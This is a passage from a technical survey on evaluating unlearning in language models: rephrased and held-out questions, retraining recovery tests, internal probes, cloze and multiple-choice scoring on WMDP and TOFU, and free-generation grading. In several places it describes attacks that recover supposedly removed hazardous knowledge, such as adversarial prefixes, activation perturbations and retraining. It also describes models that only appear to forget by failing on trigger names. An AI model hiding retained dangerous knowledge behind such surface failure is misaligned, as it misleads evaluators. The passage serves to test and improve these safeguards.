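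Many of the methods had hardly forgotten the original questions either, though Wang and colleagues present such results as a failure to generalise. On the Harry Potter questions with Llama2-7b, gradient ascent left a probability of 69% on the original wordings and 66% on the new ones, compared with about 19% on both for the reference model. On the invented authors, with 5% of them in the forget set, the probabilities were 83% and 60%. Without the original model's scores on the same rewordings, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the original and new wordings is due to forgetting. The researchers had also adjusted the learning rates so that every method kept about the same general usefulness, which may have limited how much some of them forgot.

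A later comparison with a reasoning model based on Llama is easier to interpret, because it lists the original questions and the variants side by side:

| Questions | Probability of the correct answer, seven existing methods |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 35–43% |
| New wording | 36–43% |
| One-hop | 55–59% |

Here, rewording a question makes almost no difference, but questions that use the fact as an intermediate step still draw out more of the answer. Rewording can matter in individual cases, though. When asked which genre an invented author was known for, one unlearned model answered travel writing, but it gave the correct answer, French literature, after the question was reworded slightly.

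### New questions about the same facts

Peleg and colleagues keep the facts fixed and vary the questions much more systematically. Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Training uses direct and reverse questions about all 25 facts in a topic, and the test adds indirect questions, which never name the topic. SUITE therefore tests new questions about the same facts, but no new facts about the topic.

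Each question appears as ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Different language models wrote the training and test versions. An LLM judge counts a fact as known if the tested model states it in response to any version.

The researchers also built a narrower training set, LKF*, to test what the variety adds. It follows the design of an earlier benchmark, and its forget set contains only direct questions. The RMU result described earlier came from training on LKF*, and the same comparison is available for other methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred and lowers their probability more gently. PDU balances forgetting against retention as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn trains the model towards a refusal. All the figures are percentages of the Challenger facts that a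 small Llama model still revealed.

| Method | LKF* training: direct | Direct and indirect | All forms | SUITE training: direct | Direct and indirect | All forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 36 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

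Training on SUITE improves the totals for every method except RMU. But SUITE's training data contains reverse questions and the narrower set has none, so NPO's fall from 96% to 12% on reverse questions mostly reflects practice on that type of question. Neither training set contains indirect questions, so they are a better measure of how far forgetting spreads. The gains there are smaller: from 28% to 12% for NPO, from 24% to 20% for PDU, and from 80% to 68% for RMU. PDU's improvement of four percentage points is one fact out of 25, on one topic.

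The scores on reverse questions are also weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than they seem. Each reverse question gives a detail and asks which topic it belongs to, so all 25 have much the same answer. A model that has kept only the link between a shuttle breaking apart and the name "Challenger" could answer many of them correctly. The indirect questions provide stronger evidence because the model has to produce the detail itself. Under LKF* training, these questions recovered 19 facts that RMU had appeared to remove.

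Peleg and colleagues then had the small Llama model unlearn all four topics in turn, using SUITE's training data. The existing methods left 14–38% of the facts recoverable by at least one question, compared with 3% for their own method, JensUn++. Adding questions in French and Spanish, role-play prompts and other attempts to get around the training raised these figures by at most two percentage points. For these facts, training on varied questions therefore protected against several kinds of question it had not included.

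Another experiment suggests that forgetting can depend on how many names from the topic a prompt contains. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, study what they call knowledge entanglement, meaning how closely a piece of knowledge connects to the rest of what a model has learned. They drew networks of people, places and things that occur together in the Harry Potter books, and in Wikipedia articles about United States senators. They then scored each prompt by the entities it names:

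influence score = sum over named entities of (times named × 0.85^d)

Here d is the number of links from the entity to the nearest prominent one in the network. An entity that is two links away and named once in the prompt adds 0.85², or about 0.72.

Before unlearning, four models recalled facts more often when the prompt had a higher score, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's method, which retrains the model towards generic text, the correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on the retain set, they turned negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. The researchers attribute this to closely connected facts sharing parameters, which gradient ascent damages repeatedly.

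To test whether the score itself matters, they rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities while asking for the same fact. For example, they replaced "the legislation" with the name of a particular bill. Raising the scores of low-scoring prompts increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69 in the models trained on generic text but reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 in those trained by gradient ascent. Lowering the scores of high-scoring prompts reduced recall in the first group and increased it in the second.

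Shah, Hu and Le take this as evidence that unlearning acts on the underlying structure of the knowledge. A simpler explanation is also possible. Extra names give a model more clues, which would help if its links to the facts had only weakened, whereas a model trained by gradient ascent may have learned to fail when a prompt contains many names from the forget set. Shah, Hu and Le's explanation is also hard to reconcile with one of the results. Before any rewriting, the gradient-ascent models recalled the high-scoring prompts more often than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), although a negative correlation would imply the reverse.

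### Facts the forget set never covered

SUITE contains facts that neither the forget questions nor the LKF* retain questions covered, but Peleg and colleagues use them for another purpose. They sort retain questions into 16 tiers by closeness to the topic. Questions in the nearest tier cover the Challenger orbiter apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, then other space missions and accidents. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test.

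Under their boundary, a model should keep the nearest tier. If a developer wanted to remove everything about the orbiter, the same questions would test held-out concepts, and losing them would count as success. The original model answered 44% of them correctly. After LKF* training, the score fell to 0% with four of the six methods, and to 12% and 16% with the other two. Scores on distant tiers usually fell much less, although GradDiff cut the average for tiers 6 to 15 from 48% to 19%. So on direct questions, forgetting reached unlisted facts about the same object.

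Forgetting that spreads to held-out questions may not have removed the knowledge behind them. Peleg and colleagues include questions that share only a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean. Most methods damaged answers to these questions. The word "Challenger" disrupted the RMU model's answers wherever it appeared with a capital letter, but lowercase "challenger" did not. The same model scored 0% on the nearest tier, yet indirect questions still drew out most of the facts about the disaster. A developer who wanted to remove all knowledge of the orbiter might take that 0% as proof of success, when the model had probably learned to fail on the name. Ruling this out would require indirect questions about the held-out facts as well.

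The school science questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are another partial test. Each new question may require a fact that the training questions never mentioned, so these questions resemble held-out concepts more closely than new entailment problems do. Accuracy stayed at 86% on the easier set and fell to 50% on the harder one. These results conflict, and school science is far broader than most topics a developer would want to remove. WMDP's cyber questions are also inconclusive because their single accuracy figure combines covered and held-out concepts.

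Kim and colleagues' experiment with invented authors remains the closest thing to a direct measurement. Almost all the apparent spread of forgetting to omitted facts turned out to be general damage. The experiment used plain gradient ascent on 20 authors, and the facts about an invented author may have little in common except the author's name. The concepts in a real topic explain and depend on each other, so forgetting could spread further among them, or the surviving concepts could help a model rebuild the lost ones.

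The evidence on truly held-out concepts therefore consists of one small controlled comparison and several results that have more than one explanation. That evidence shows that developers can't assume forgetting will spread through a topic, but it is too limited to estimate how far forgetting usually spreads or to rank the methods by how well they spread it.

### Facts held out of retraining

A model that fails on a held-out concept may still contain the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024) test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They choose facts that are independent of one another, so learning some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on some, and ask about the others. Retraining makes the model more likely to answer that kind of question, but it doesn't teach the answers to the remaining questions.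 If the model gets those right, the information was still in its parameters.

They compare the unlearned model with the original one after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the remaining facts / accuracy of the original model on them

Recovery rates were above 88% for three sets of facts that the models had learned in pre-training: the years of events, general exam questions and material from WMDP. A model that had lost all this knowledge would still have a recovery rate above zero, because it could guess. For example, if the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, so the unlearned model would have kept about four-fifths of the original's advantage over chance.

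Deeb and Roger varied the strength of unlearning to check whether the methods failed only because training also had to protect everything else. Even when unlearning was strong enough to cause large losses on the retain set, retraining brought the forgotten facts back.

Their fourth set paired invented names with random birthdays, which they taught to the model by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered these facts too. A reviewer then found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. With the duplicates removed, retraining no longer recovered the birthdays, so unlearning seems to have removed them from the parameters. The results for the three pre-training sets did not change.

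In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to some of the model's layers and applied gradient ascent only to others, which left the stored facts untouched. The retraining test recovered these hidden birthdays, so its failure to recover birthdays elsewhere is reasonable evidence that they were removed.

It is unclear why the birthdays were easier to remove. Facts added by a short round of fine-tuning may be stored less firmly than facts that appeared many times in pre-training. Alternatively, random birthdays may be easy to remove because they are unconnected to one another. The years of events count against the second explanation, because they also seem largely unconnected but retraining recovered them. One dataset can't show which explanation is right, but the result raises doubts about experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them. TOFU works this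 way, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the Harry Potter and general-fact questions before unlearning. Methods that succeed in such experiments may do worse on what a model learned in pre-training. SUITE avoids the problem by using real events that its models had already learned about.

Retraining could rebuild knowledge that unlearning had removed. If a model lost everything about beekeeping but kept the surrounding biology, retraining on a few facts about hives might let it infer a good deal about swarming. Requiring the retraining facts to be independent of the tested ones is meant to prevent this, and it works well for dates. Concepts within a topic are rarely so independent, so an evaluator would have to choose the retraining facts as carefully as the held-out questions.

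These experiments do not measure whether forgetting spreads, because the forget set covered all the facts in them. An evaluator could combine the two designs by leaving propolis out of the forget set, retraining the model on other beekeeping facts after unlearning, and asking about propolis before and after the retraining. If the model failed before retraining and succeeded afterwards, forgetting had spread to propolis but had only suppressed the knowledge, not removed it.

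### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also check what a model contains without retraining it, by looking at its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the hidden states alone. The probe worked about as well after the random-answer training as before, even in tasks where forgetting had spread to new questions and the model's own answers had fallen to the level of guessing.

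The probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from what the model kept. Running the same probe on a model that never had the skill would show how much. Still, the result is a warning that a model can fail held-out questions because the last steps of producing an answer have changed, while its earlier layers still separate right answers from wrong ones.

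Wang and colleagues looked for specific answers instead. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens and tracked the first important token of the correct answer. In models that had unlearned by gradient ascent, the token's rank rose quickly in the middle layers and was still high in the final layers, where the model produces its output. In these cases the model had not fully forgotten the answer even in its output, so the measurement does not reveal knowledge hidden by apparently successful unlearning.

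Jia and colleagues included a similar metric, the logit lens, among their seven and applied it to text outside the forget set. It takes the prediction from an earlier layer and measures how much probability that prediction gives to a sentence. For the fantasy novel, all six unlearned models showed clearly less forgetting on the generated sentences than on the forget set. Only one of six did for biological weapons, and none did for toxic comments. The results therefore depend on the subject inside the models as well as in their outputs, although the doubt about how predictable the generated sentences were from the start applies here too.

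ConceptVectors, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues, examines a model's parameters directly. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method projects parts of the model onto its vocabulary to find vectors associated with a concept. For example, a vector that strongly promotes words such as "hive", "nectar" and "queen" might encode some knowledge of beekeeping. Because the method does not depend on how a question is worded, it is useful when a model may have learned to fail only on certain wordings. If the vector is unchanged after unlearning, the developer has reason to suspect that the knowledge remains.

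A damaged vector is weaker evidence of forgetting than passing a retraining test. The model could store facts about propolis elsewhere, and a developer who knows which vectors the benchmark inspects could alter only those and leave the rest of the topic in place. A retraining test is harder to pass this way because the evaluator does not need to know in advance where the model stores a fact.

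## Cloze scores and what they measure

There are several ways to turn a model's token probabilities into a cloze score, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Scoring a single answer

Most answers are longer than one token. A model might read "propolis" as "prop", "ol" and "is", for example. The probability of a whole answer *a* after a question *q* is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the question and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so evaluators usually add logarithms instead:

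total log-likelihood = log P(a | q) = sum over tokens of log P(token | q, earlier tokens)

A cloze score measures how likely the model is to produce one exact answer. If the score is the natural logarithm of that probability, a fall from −0.5 to −5.5 means the answer has become about 150 times less likely.

The total is less useful for comparing answers of different lengths, because every extra token lowers it. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The totals are 0.09 and 0.047, so the short answer wins even though the model finds each of its tokens harder to predict. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, correct for length with

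per-token likelihood = P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

where |a| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two answers now score 0.3 and 0.6, and the longer one wins. Length-corrected perplexity is the reciprocal, 3.3 and 1.7 here, and a lower value means a likelier answer. Per-token likelihood and length-corrected perplexity always put answers in the same order.

A per-token likelihood can be high for an answer that the model would almost never give. Suppose the name of the foulbrood bacterium, *Paenibacillus larvae*, has six tokens, the first with a probability of 0.001 and the others, which the spelling nearly determines, with 0.99 each. The model would give this answer less than once in a thousand attempts, yet its per-token likelihood is 0.31. A paper that reports a "probability" of 0.31 should therefore state the formula.

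The score also needs a standard of comparison. Xu and colleagues don't assume that lower is better, and compare the unlearned model with a reference model. They combine the per-token likelihood with two measures of how well the model reproduces the right answer, then calculate

forget degree = max(0, 1 − |F / F_ref − 1|)

where F is the unlearned model's combined score and F_ref is the reference model's. If the reference scores 0.20, a model that scores 0.30 gets a forget degree of 0.5, and so does one that scores 0.10. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent had a forget degree of zero after 60 successive removal requests. The matching measure on the retain set was also zero, because the training had ruined the model's answers to everything. A rule that lower is better would have called this excellent forgetting.

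Some papers use "cloze" for a different measurement. In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) give a model a person's name and a sentence with a blank for a detail such as the person's job. The model writes the missing words, and only an exact match counts as correct. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the same task. This is a short form of free generation, and its score behaves differently from a likelihood. If the probability of "propolis" falls from 0.60 to 0.35 but the word remains the most likely answer, a model that always writes its most likely answer is still marked correct. Exact matching also marks the synonym "bee glue" wrong.

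### Ranking the answer against alternatives

An evaluator can also score the right answer and several wrong ones, then check whether the right one scores highest. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) defines accuracy on WMDP's biology questions this way, as the share of questions for which the right answer has the highest total log-likelihood. If the evaluator scores each candidate without showing the model the others, the result is a cloze score expressed as a ranking rather than a multiple-choice score.

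In the following invented example, a model reads "Honeybees seal the cracks in their hive with a sticky resin, and beekeepers call this resin", before and after unlearning:

| Continuation | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| propolis | 0.60 | 0.004 | 150-fold fall |
| beeswax | 0.15 | 0.001 | 150-fold fall |
| royal jelly | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 60-fold fall |
| honeydew | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50-fold fall |
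| anything else | 0.21 | 0.9943 | nearly 5-fold rise |

The absolute probability of "propolis" has fallen almost to zero, but the word still ranks first, so a ranking test marks the question correct both times. Its share of the four candidates' total probability has only fallen from 76% to 70%.

The verdicts differ because the training made every bee-related answer much less likely. An absolute score includes all of that fall, but in a ranking, a fall shared by all the candidates cancels out, and "propolis" is four times as likely as "beeswax" both before and after. A model that had never learned about beekeeping would have little basis for ranking "propolis" higher, and might well favour "beeswax" because it is the more common word. The remaining preference is therefore evidence that the model has kept the fact, and the low absolute probability shows only that it is unlikely to state the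 fact in reply to this prompt. Neither score shows what text now accounts for the other 99.4% of the probability.

Accuracy can also fall sharply when the probability of the right answer barely changes. Suppose the original model gives the right answer, "propolis", a probability of 0.30 and "beeswax" 0.25, and training changes these to 0.28 and 0.35. "Propolis" has lost only a fifteenth of its probability, but accuracy on the question drops from 100% to zero because "beeswax" now ranks higher. A method that trains the model towards a substitute answer could have this effect.

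A ranking also depends on which options the evaluator includes. *Leak@$k$* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model ranked it first on 12.4% of questions, a model unlearned with RMU on 62.5%, and one unlearned with NPO on 94.2%. The usual test includes only the four substantive answers, so an unlearned model's score depends on how it ranks answers that it would mostly rank below "I don't know".

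### How low a score should go

Researchers commonly treat lower WMDP accuracy as better, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) both do. This makes sense only until accuracy falls to that of a model without the knowledge, which is 25% if the model guesses blindly.

Accuracy well below 25% suggests suppression. On 100 questions, a guesser would get ten or fewer right about once in 7,000 attempts. A model that scores this low can probably still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but has learned to give the right ones lower scores. The evaluator can check by recording where the right answer ranks among the four options. With guessing, it would rank last about a quarter of the time. If it ranks last on 70% of questions, anyone could recover most of the answers by picking the model's lowest-scoring option.

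Examiners choose wrong options that are tempting, so a model with no knowledge of beekeeping might choose "beeswax" every time and score below 25%. This explanation needs to be ruled out before a low score is treated as a sign of suppression. If a reference model scores just as low on the same questions, the low score is not evidence of suppression.

The proper target can also lie above 25%. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* looked at this for WMDP's cyber questions. In a sample of 128, human raters judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command compresses a file. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) assumes that a successfully unlearned model would guess on the other 108 and keep its original accuracy of 58% on these 20:

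(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

The harmless questions look easier than the rest, so 58% may be too low. A model that answered all 20 harmless questions correctly would score about 37%. On either assumption, a method that lowers accuracy to 25% has removed knowledge the developer had no reason to remove.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

A model without the knowledge can also beat 25% by exploiting how the questions are written. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. They built two stricter tests from these questions.

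To build a "robust" multiple-choice test, the researchers showed three large models the answer options without the question. The models chose correctly 50–55% of the time. All three got 405 questions right, whereas three independent random guessers would all have been right on only about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions, which left 868 for the test.

For the cloze test, *Deep Ignorance* used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers, and removed them, leaving 1,076. The tested model reads each question four times, each time followed by a different candidate answer, and the answer with the highest length-corrected likelihood counts as its choice. The model never sees the options together, so it cannot compare them. Chance is again 25%, because one of the four answers is always chosen.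 Both sets of questions are in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

O'Brien and colleagues used these tests on models that had seen little of the topic, which few unlearning studies can do. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text with material related to biological threats removed. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase of training, but in a shorter final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let many back in. The filtered models are close to the reference model that unlearning is supposed to imitate, so a good test of ignorance should score them near chance.

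| Model | All questions | Removed as shortcuts | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | near chance |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | near chance |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |

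The cloze test passes this check. The filtered models score about 40% on the full benchmark, which an evaluator might take as a sign that they still know much of the topic. Even on the robust questions, they score about nine points above chance. That margin could come from shortcuts the screening missed or from knowledge that remained after filtering.

The screening may also have removed questions that test real knowledge. Strong filtering lowered accuracy by 24 points on the discarded questions but by less than nine on the robust ones. If models had answered the discarded questions only through test-taking tricks, filtering out biology should have made little difference. More likely, a model with some knowledge of virology can often pick out the one true statement in a list without seeing the question.

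Cloze and multiple-choice scores don't rank ordinary models in the same order. Llama scores higher than Tulu in every multiple-choice column but lower on cloze. Gemma beats the unfiltered model by nine points on robust multiple choice but ties with it on cloze. The cloze test also leaves little room to detect partial forgetting, because the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance and the margin of error on 1,076 questions is about three points, even if every question is treated as independent.

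### Filtering compared with circuit-breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit-breaking, which they applied to the unfiltered model after training. Circuit-breaking changes the activations that text about the topic produces so that their direction is unrelated to the original one, and is meant to leave activations on other text unchanged. The filtered models did slightly better on cloze, where they scored at about chance, while circuit-breaking did slightly better on multiple choice. Which method looked better therefore depended on the test format.

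A plausible reason is that multiple-choice questions, unlike cloze prompts, let a filtered model compare four options about viruses and use clues in their wording. Circuit-breaking disrupts how the model processes the options, so it blocks these shortcuts as well as the knowledge.

Further experiments support this reading. In one, the researchers searched for disturbances to the models' internal activations that would bring out correct answers. These raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not work on cloze. The researchers suspect that the disturbances gave the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions, since tricks that depend on seeing the options cannot help on cloze.

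In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the training data. They expected scores on the threat questions to fall further, but on most of the tests the scores were more likely to rise. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, and the researchers suggest that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A small rise in accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

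Having seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training does not explain why the weakly filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one. Further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened for biology, raised robust accuracy by about two points for both models and left the gap between them unchanged.

Filtering and circuit-breaking differed most clearly when the prompt contained the information needed to answer. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit-breaking still tended not to answer correctly.

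The filtered models' success at answering questions when given a relevant passage is a weakness for a developer worried about misuse, because a user could supply the dangerous text through a search tool. But it is also evidence that the models lack knowledge of the topic rather than the ability to handle it. Someone who has never heard of propolis can still read a paragraph about it and answer a question. A model that can't do so has become worse at handling the subject, and its low score without the paragraph may have the same cause. Asking held-out questions with and without a supporting passage is an easy way to separate missing knowledge from this kind of damage.

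Circuit-breaking and filtering both produced low scores at first, but retraining confirmed that circuit-breaking had left the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no focus on biology, quickly undid the circuit-breaking. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores, and those models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on threat-related biology. Without retraining, neither cloze nor multiple-choice tests could have shown this difference.

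These results come from one topic and from fairly weak models that had no training as chat assistants. The study did not grade open-ended answers about biology. Its filter terms included words as general as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the filtered models also lost much of the surrounding biology, which may have helped lower their cloze scores to chance.

### Dependence on the reference answer

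A cloze score measures only the probability of the wording the evaluator chose, so a model that now assigns a higher probability to "bee glue" than to "propolis" could seem to have lost the fact. Adding up the probabilities of several acceptable answers helps, but nobody can list every way of stating a fact.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how much the wording can matter on TOFU, which scores each question with a truth ratio:

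truth ratio = average per-token likelihood of several wrong answers / per-token likelihood of a paraphrased right answer

TOFU's forget quality is the p-value from comparing these ratios with those of a reference model. Cho and colleagues report its base-10 logarithm, so zero is the best possible result. They used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget 1% of the authors, and the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03. When they replaced the paraphrased answers with the original wording from the training data, the score fell to −31.05. The model could still recite some original answers word for word, including the answer that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

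A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, which is still a clear failure. The apparent progress was misleading, but the model never passed the test for forgetting. The −31.05 is also hard to explain, because an exact test on two sets of 40 scores, one for each question in the 1% split, can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²³. The recited answers are stronger evidence than either score, and they come from the forget set itself, where forgetting should be easiest to show.

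Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no chosen answers, called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE. The unlearned model and the reference model each write 100 answers to a question, and each model then assigns a likelihood to all of them:

FADE = average of [log P_ref(x | q) − log P_unl(x | q)] over the reference model's answers
  + average of [log P_unl(x | q) − log P_ref(x | q)] over the unlearned model's answers

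Here x is a generated answer, and "unl" stands for the unlearned model. Apart from sampling error, the result is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. Two reference models trained with different random seeds will differ a little, so the FADE between them is the realistic target.

One TOFU question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. The reference models had never trained on the answer, so they guessed. One gave its top guess, a professional videographer, a probability of about 0.30, and two others trained with different seeds also rated it fairly plausible. After unlearning, the closest of five methods gave that guess a probability of less than one in a million. The reference models, which didn't know the answer, spread probability across reasonable guesses, and none of the unlearned models reproduced that spread.

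None of the five methods lowered FADE to the level measured between two reference models. FADE rose steadily during unlearning with gradient ascent. Another method had a nearly perfect score on TOFU's own metric with the 10% split, but was still far from the reference when measured by FADE.

However, a high FADE does not show that a model has kept the knowledge. A model that recites every fact it was meant to forget and a model that only repeats one word are both far from the reference, and the second can be further away. FADE has no upper limit and uses the likelihood of whole answers, so long stretches of nonsense can dominate it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model still knows about propolis still needs a score for propolis. They can use FADE to check whether the model otherwise behaves like one that never learned the topic.

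FADE also requires a reference model, which limits it mostly to small artificial datasets. The models from *Deep Ignorance* are a rare chance to apply it to a real topic. An evaluator could make the unfiltered model unlearn a sample of the biology, then compare it with a filtered model on concepts the sample left out. Few developers could build such a pair, since O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000.

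## Free generation on unseen prompts

A cloze score measures the probability of one wording, but a user reads whatever the model generates. To test this, an evaluator gives the unlearned model open-ended prompts about held-out concepts and grades its answers.

### Writing the prompts

A good open prompt describes a situation that calls for the concept without naming it. For example, given the prompt "I opened a hive in October and needed a chisel to lift the lid. Why?", a model that has kept the concept can explain that the bees glued the lid down with resin.

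Open prompts also make it easy to depart from the style of the training text. If the forget set consists of short questions with one-sentence answers, the evaluator can ask for a letter to a new beekeeper or a diagnosis of a problem. But if the prompt is very broad, such as a request for a guide to preparing hives for winter, even a writer who knows all about propolis may leave it out. The evaluator should therefore keep only prompts that usually lead the original model to mention the concept.

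Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, propose two principles for such tests. Minimal information injection means that tests should put as little new information as possible into the model. Downstream task awareness means that tests should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing.

Their argument for the first principle concerns an attack that searches for a 100-token prefix to make an unlearned model answer WMDP's biology questions. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 15 bits and the prefix about 1,500. Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could hold all the answers that the attack seems to recover. This does not prove that the prefix supplied them, since the attackers used fewer than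 ten questions to find it and it could hardly contain answers to the rest.

Feng and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, and used that model to find a prefix. Adding the prefix to the questions raised an ordinary copy's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers from the overfitted model to the ordinary copy, or just made the copy better at multiple-choice questions. The evidence for the second principle is more direct. An attack that reached 53.9% when the model chose a letter reached only 26.3% when the researchers checked the text it wrote.

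Ordinary prompts can inject information too. A question that mentions "the sticky resin bees gather from trees" contains most of what the evaluator wants to test. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators declare a budget for injected information, but the bits in a natural question are hard to count. A simpler check is to give a reference model the same prompt. If it answers correctly, either the prompt reveals the answer or the answer is easy to guess.

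### Decoding settings and length

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Two settings control the draw. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and top-p limits the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

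A low top-p can turn sampling back into greedy decoding. At a top-p of 0.2, the most likely token is the only candidate whenever its probability is above 0.2. *Leak@$k$* found this effect on TOFU, where extra samples revealed almost nothing new at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but did reveal more at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1. An evaluator should test the settings that users will have, and also test with temperature and top-p both at 1, which samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

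The token limit on answers also affects the result. A limit of 50 tokens may cut off an answer just before the relevant fact, while a limit of 1,000 gives the model more chances to mention it by accident. The evaluator should publish the limit and the share of answers that reached it.

### Grading what the model writes

Graders should score each answer separately for correct knowledge of the concept, relevance to the prompt, and readability. If they give only one grade, they have to decide how to weigh the three. *GRACE* (2026) had three language models rate how well answers departed from the original ones. Some of the models rated meaningless repetition highly because it revealed nothing, while others marked it down as an invalid way to depart from the original answer.

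The oldest automatic method for grading knowledge is word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer, allowing gaps. Its recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. Suppose the reference is "The bees sealed the frames with propolis, a resin they gather from trees", which has 13 words:

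| Model's answer | ROUGE-L recall | Contains "propolis" | Shows the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bees sealed the frames with beeswax, a substance they make from honey. | 0.69 | No | No |
| It is sticky gum off poplar buds, and a colony varnishes its home with it. | 0.08 | No | Yes |
| Propolis is what a queen bee feeds to her larvae. | 0.15 | Yes | No |

The first answer scores highest because it copies the sentence and gets only the important part wrong. The second answer omits the expected word but describes where propolis comes from and what bees do with it. It scores lowest, and a search for "propolis" would miss it too.

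Such errors occur in real tests. In an example from *Leak@$k$*, a model described an invented author of historical fiction as a fantasy writer. The wrong answer scored 0.8 on ROUGE and 0.83 on a measure that compares numerical representations of the model's answer and the correct one. *Unlearning That Lasts* compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 queries and found poor agreement. Replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark about real-world entities. Word overlap is easier to defend when the answer is a number or a name, although it still misses synonyms.

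An entailment check uses a smaller model trained to classify whether one text implies another. The tested model's answer is the premise and the reference answer is the conclusion. This should reject the beeswax answer, but the poplar answer is harder to judge because the checker must identify the gum as propolis. The verdict is binary, so an answer that gives the source of propolis but not its use may count as revealing nothing. *Leak@$k$* describes a version in which the checker receives the two texts without the question, so it may also reject a correct one-word answer that makes sense only as a reply.

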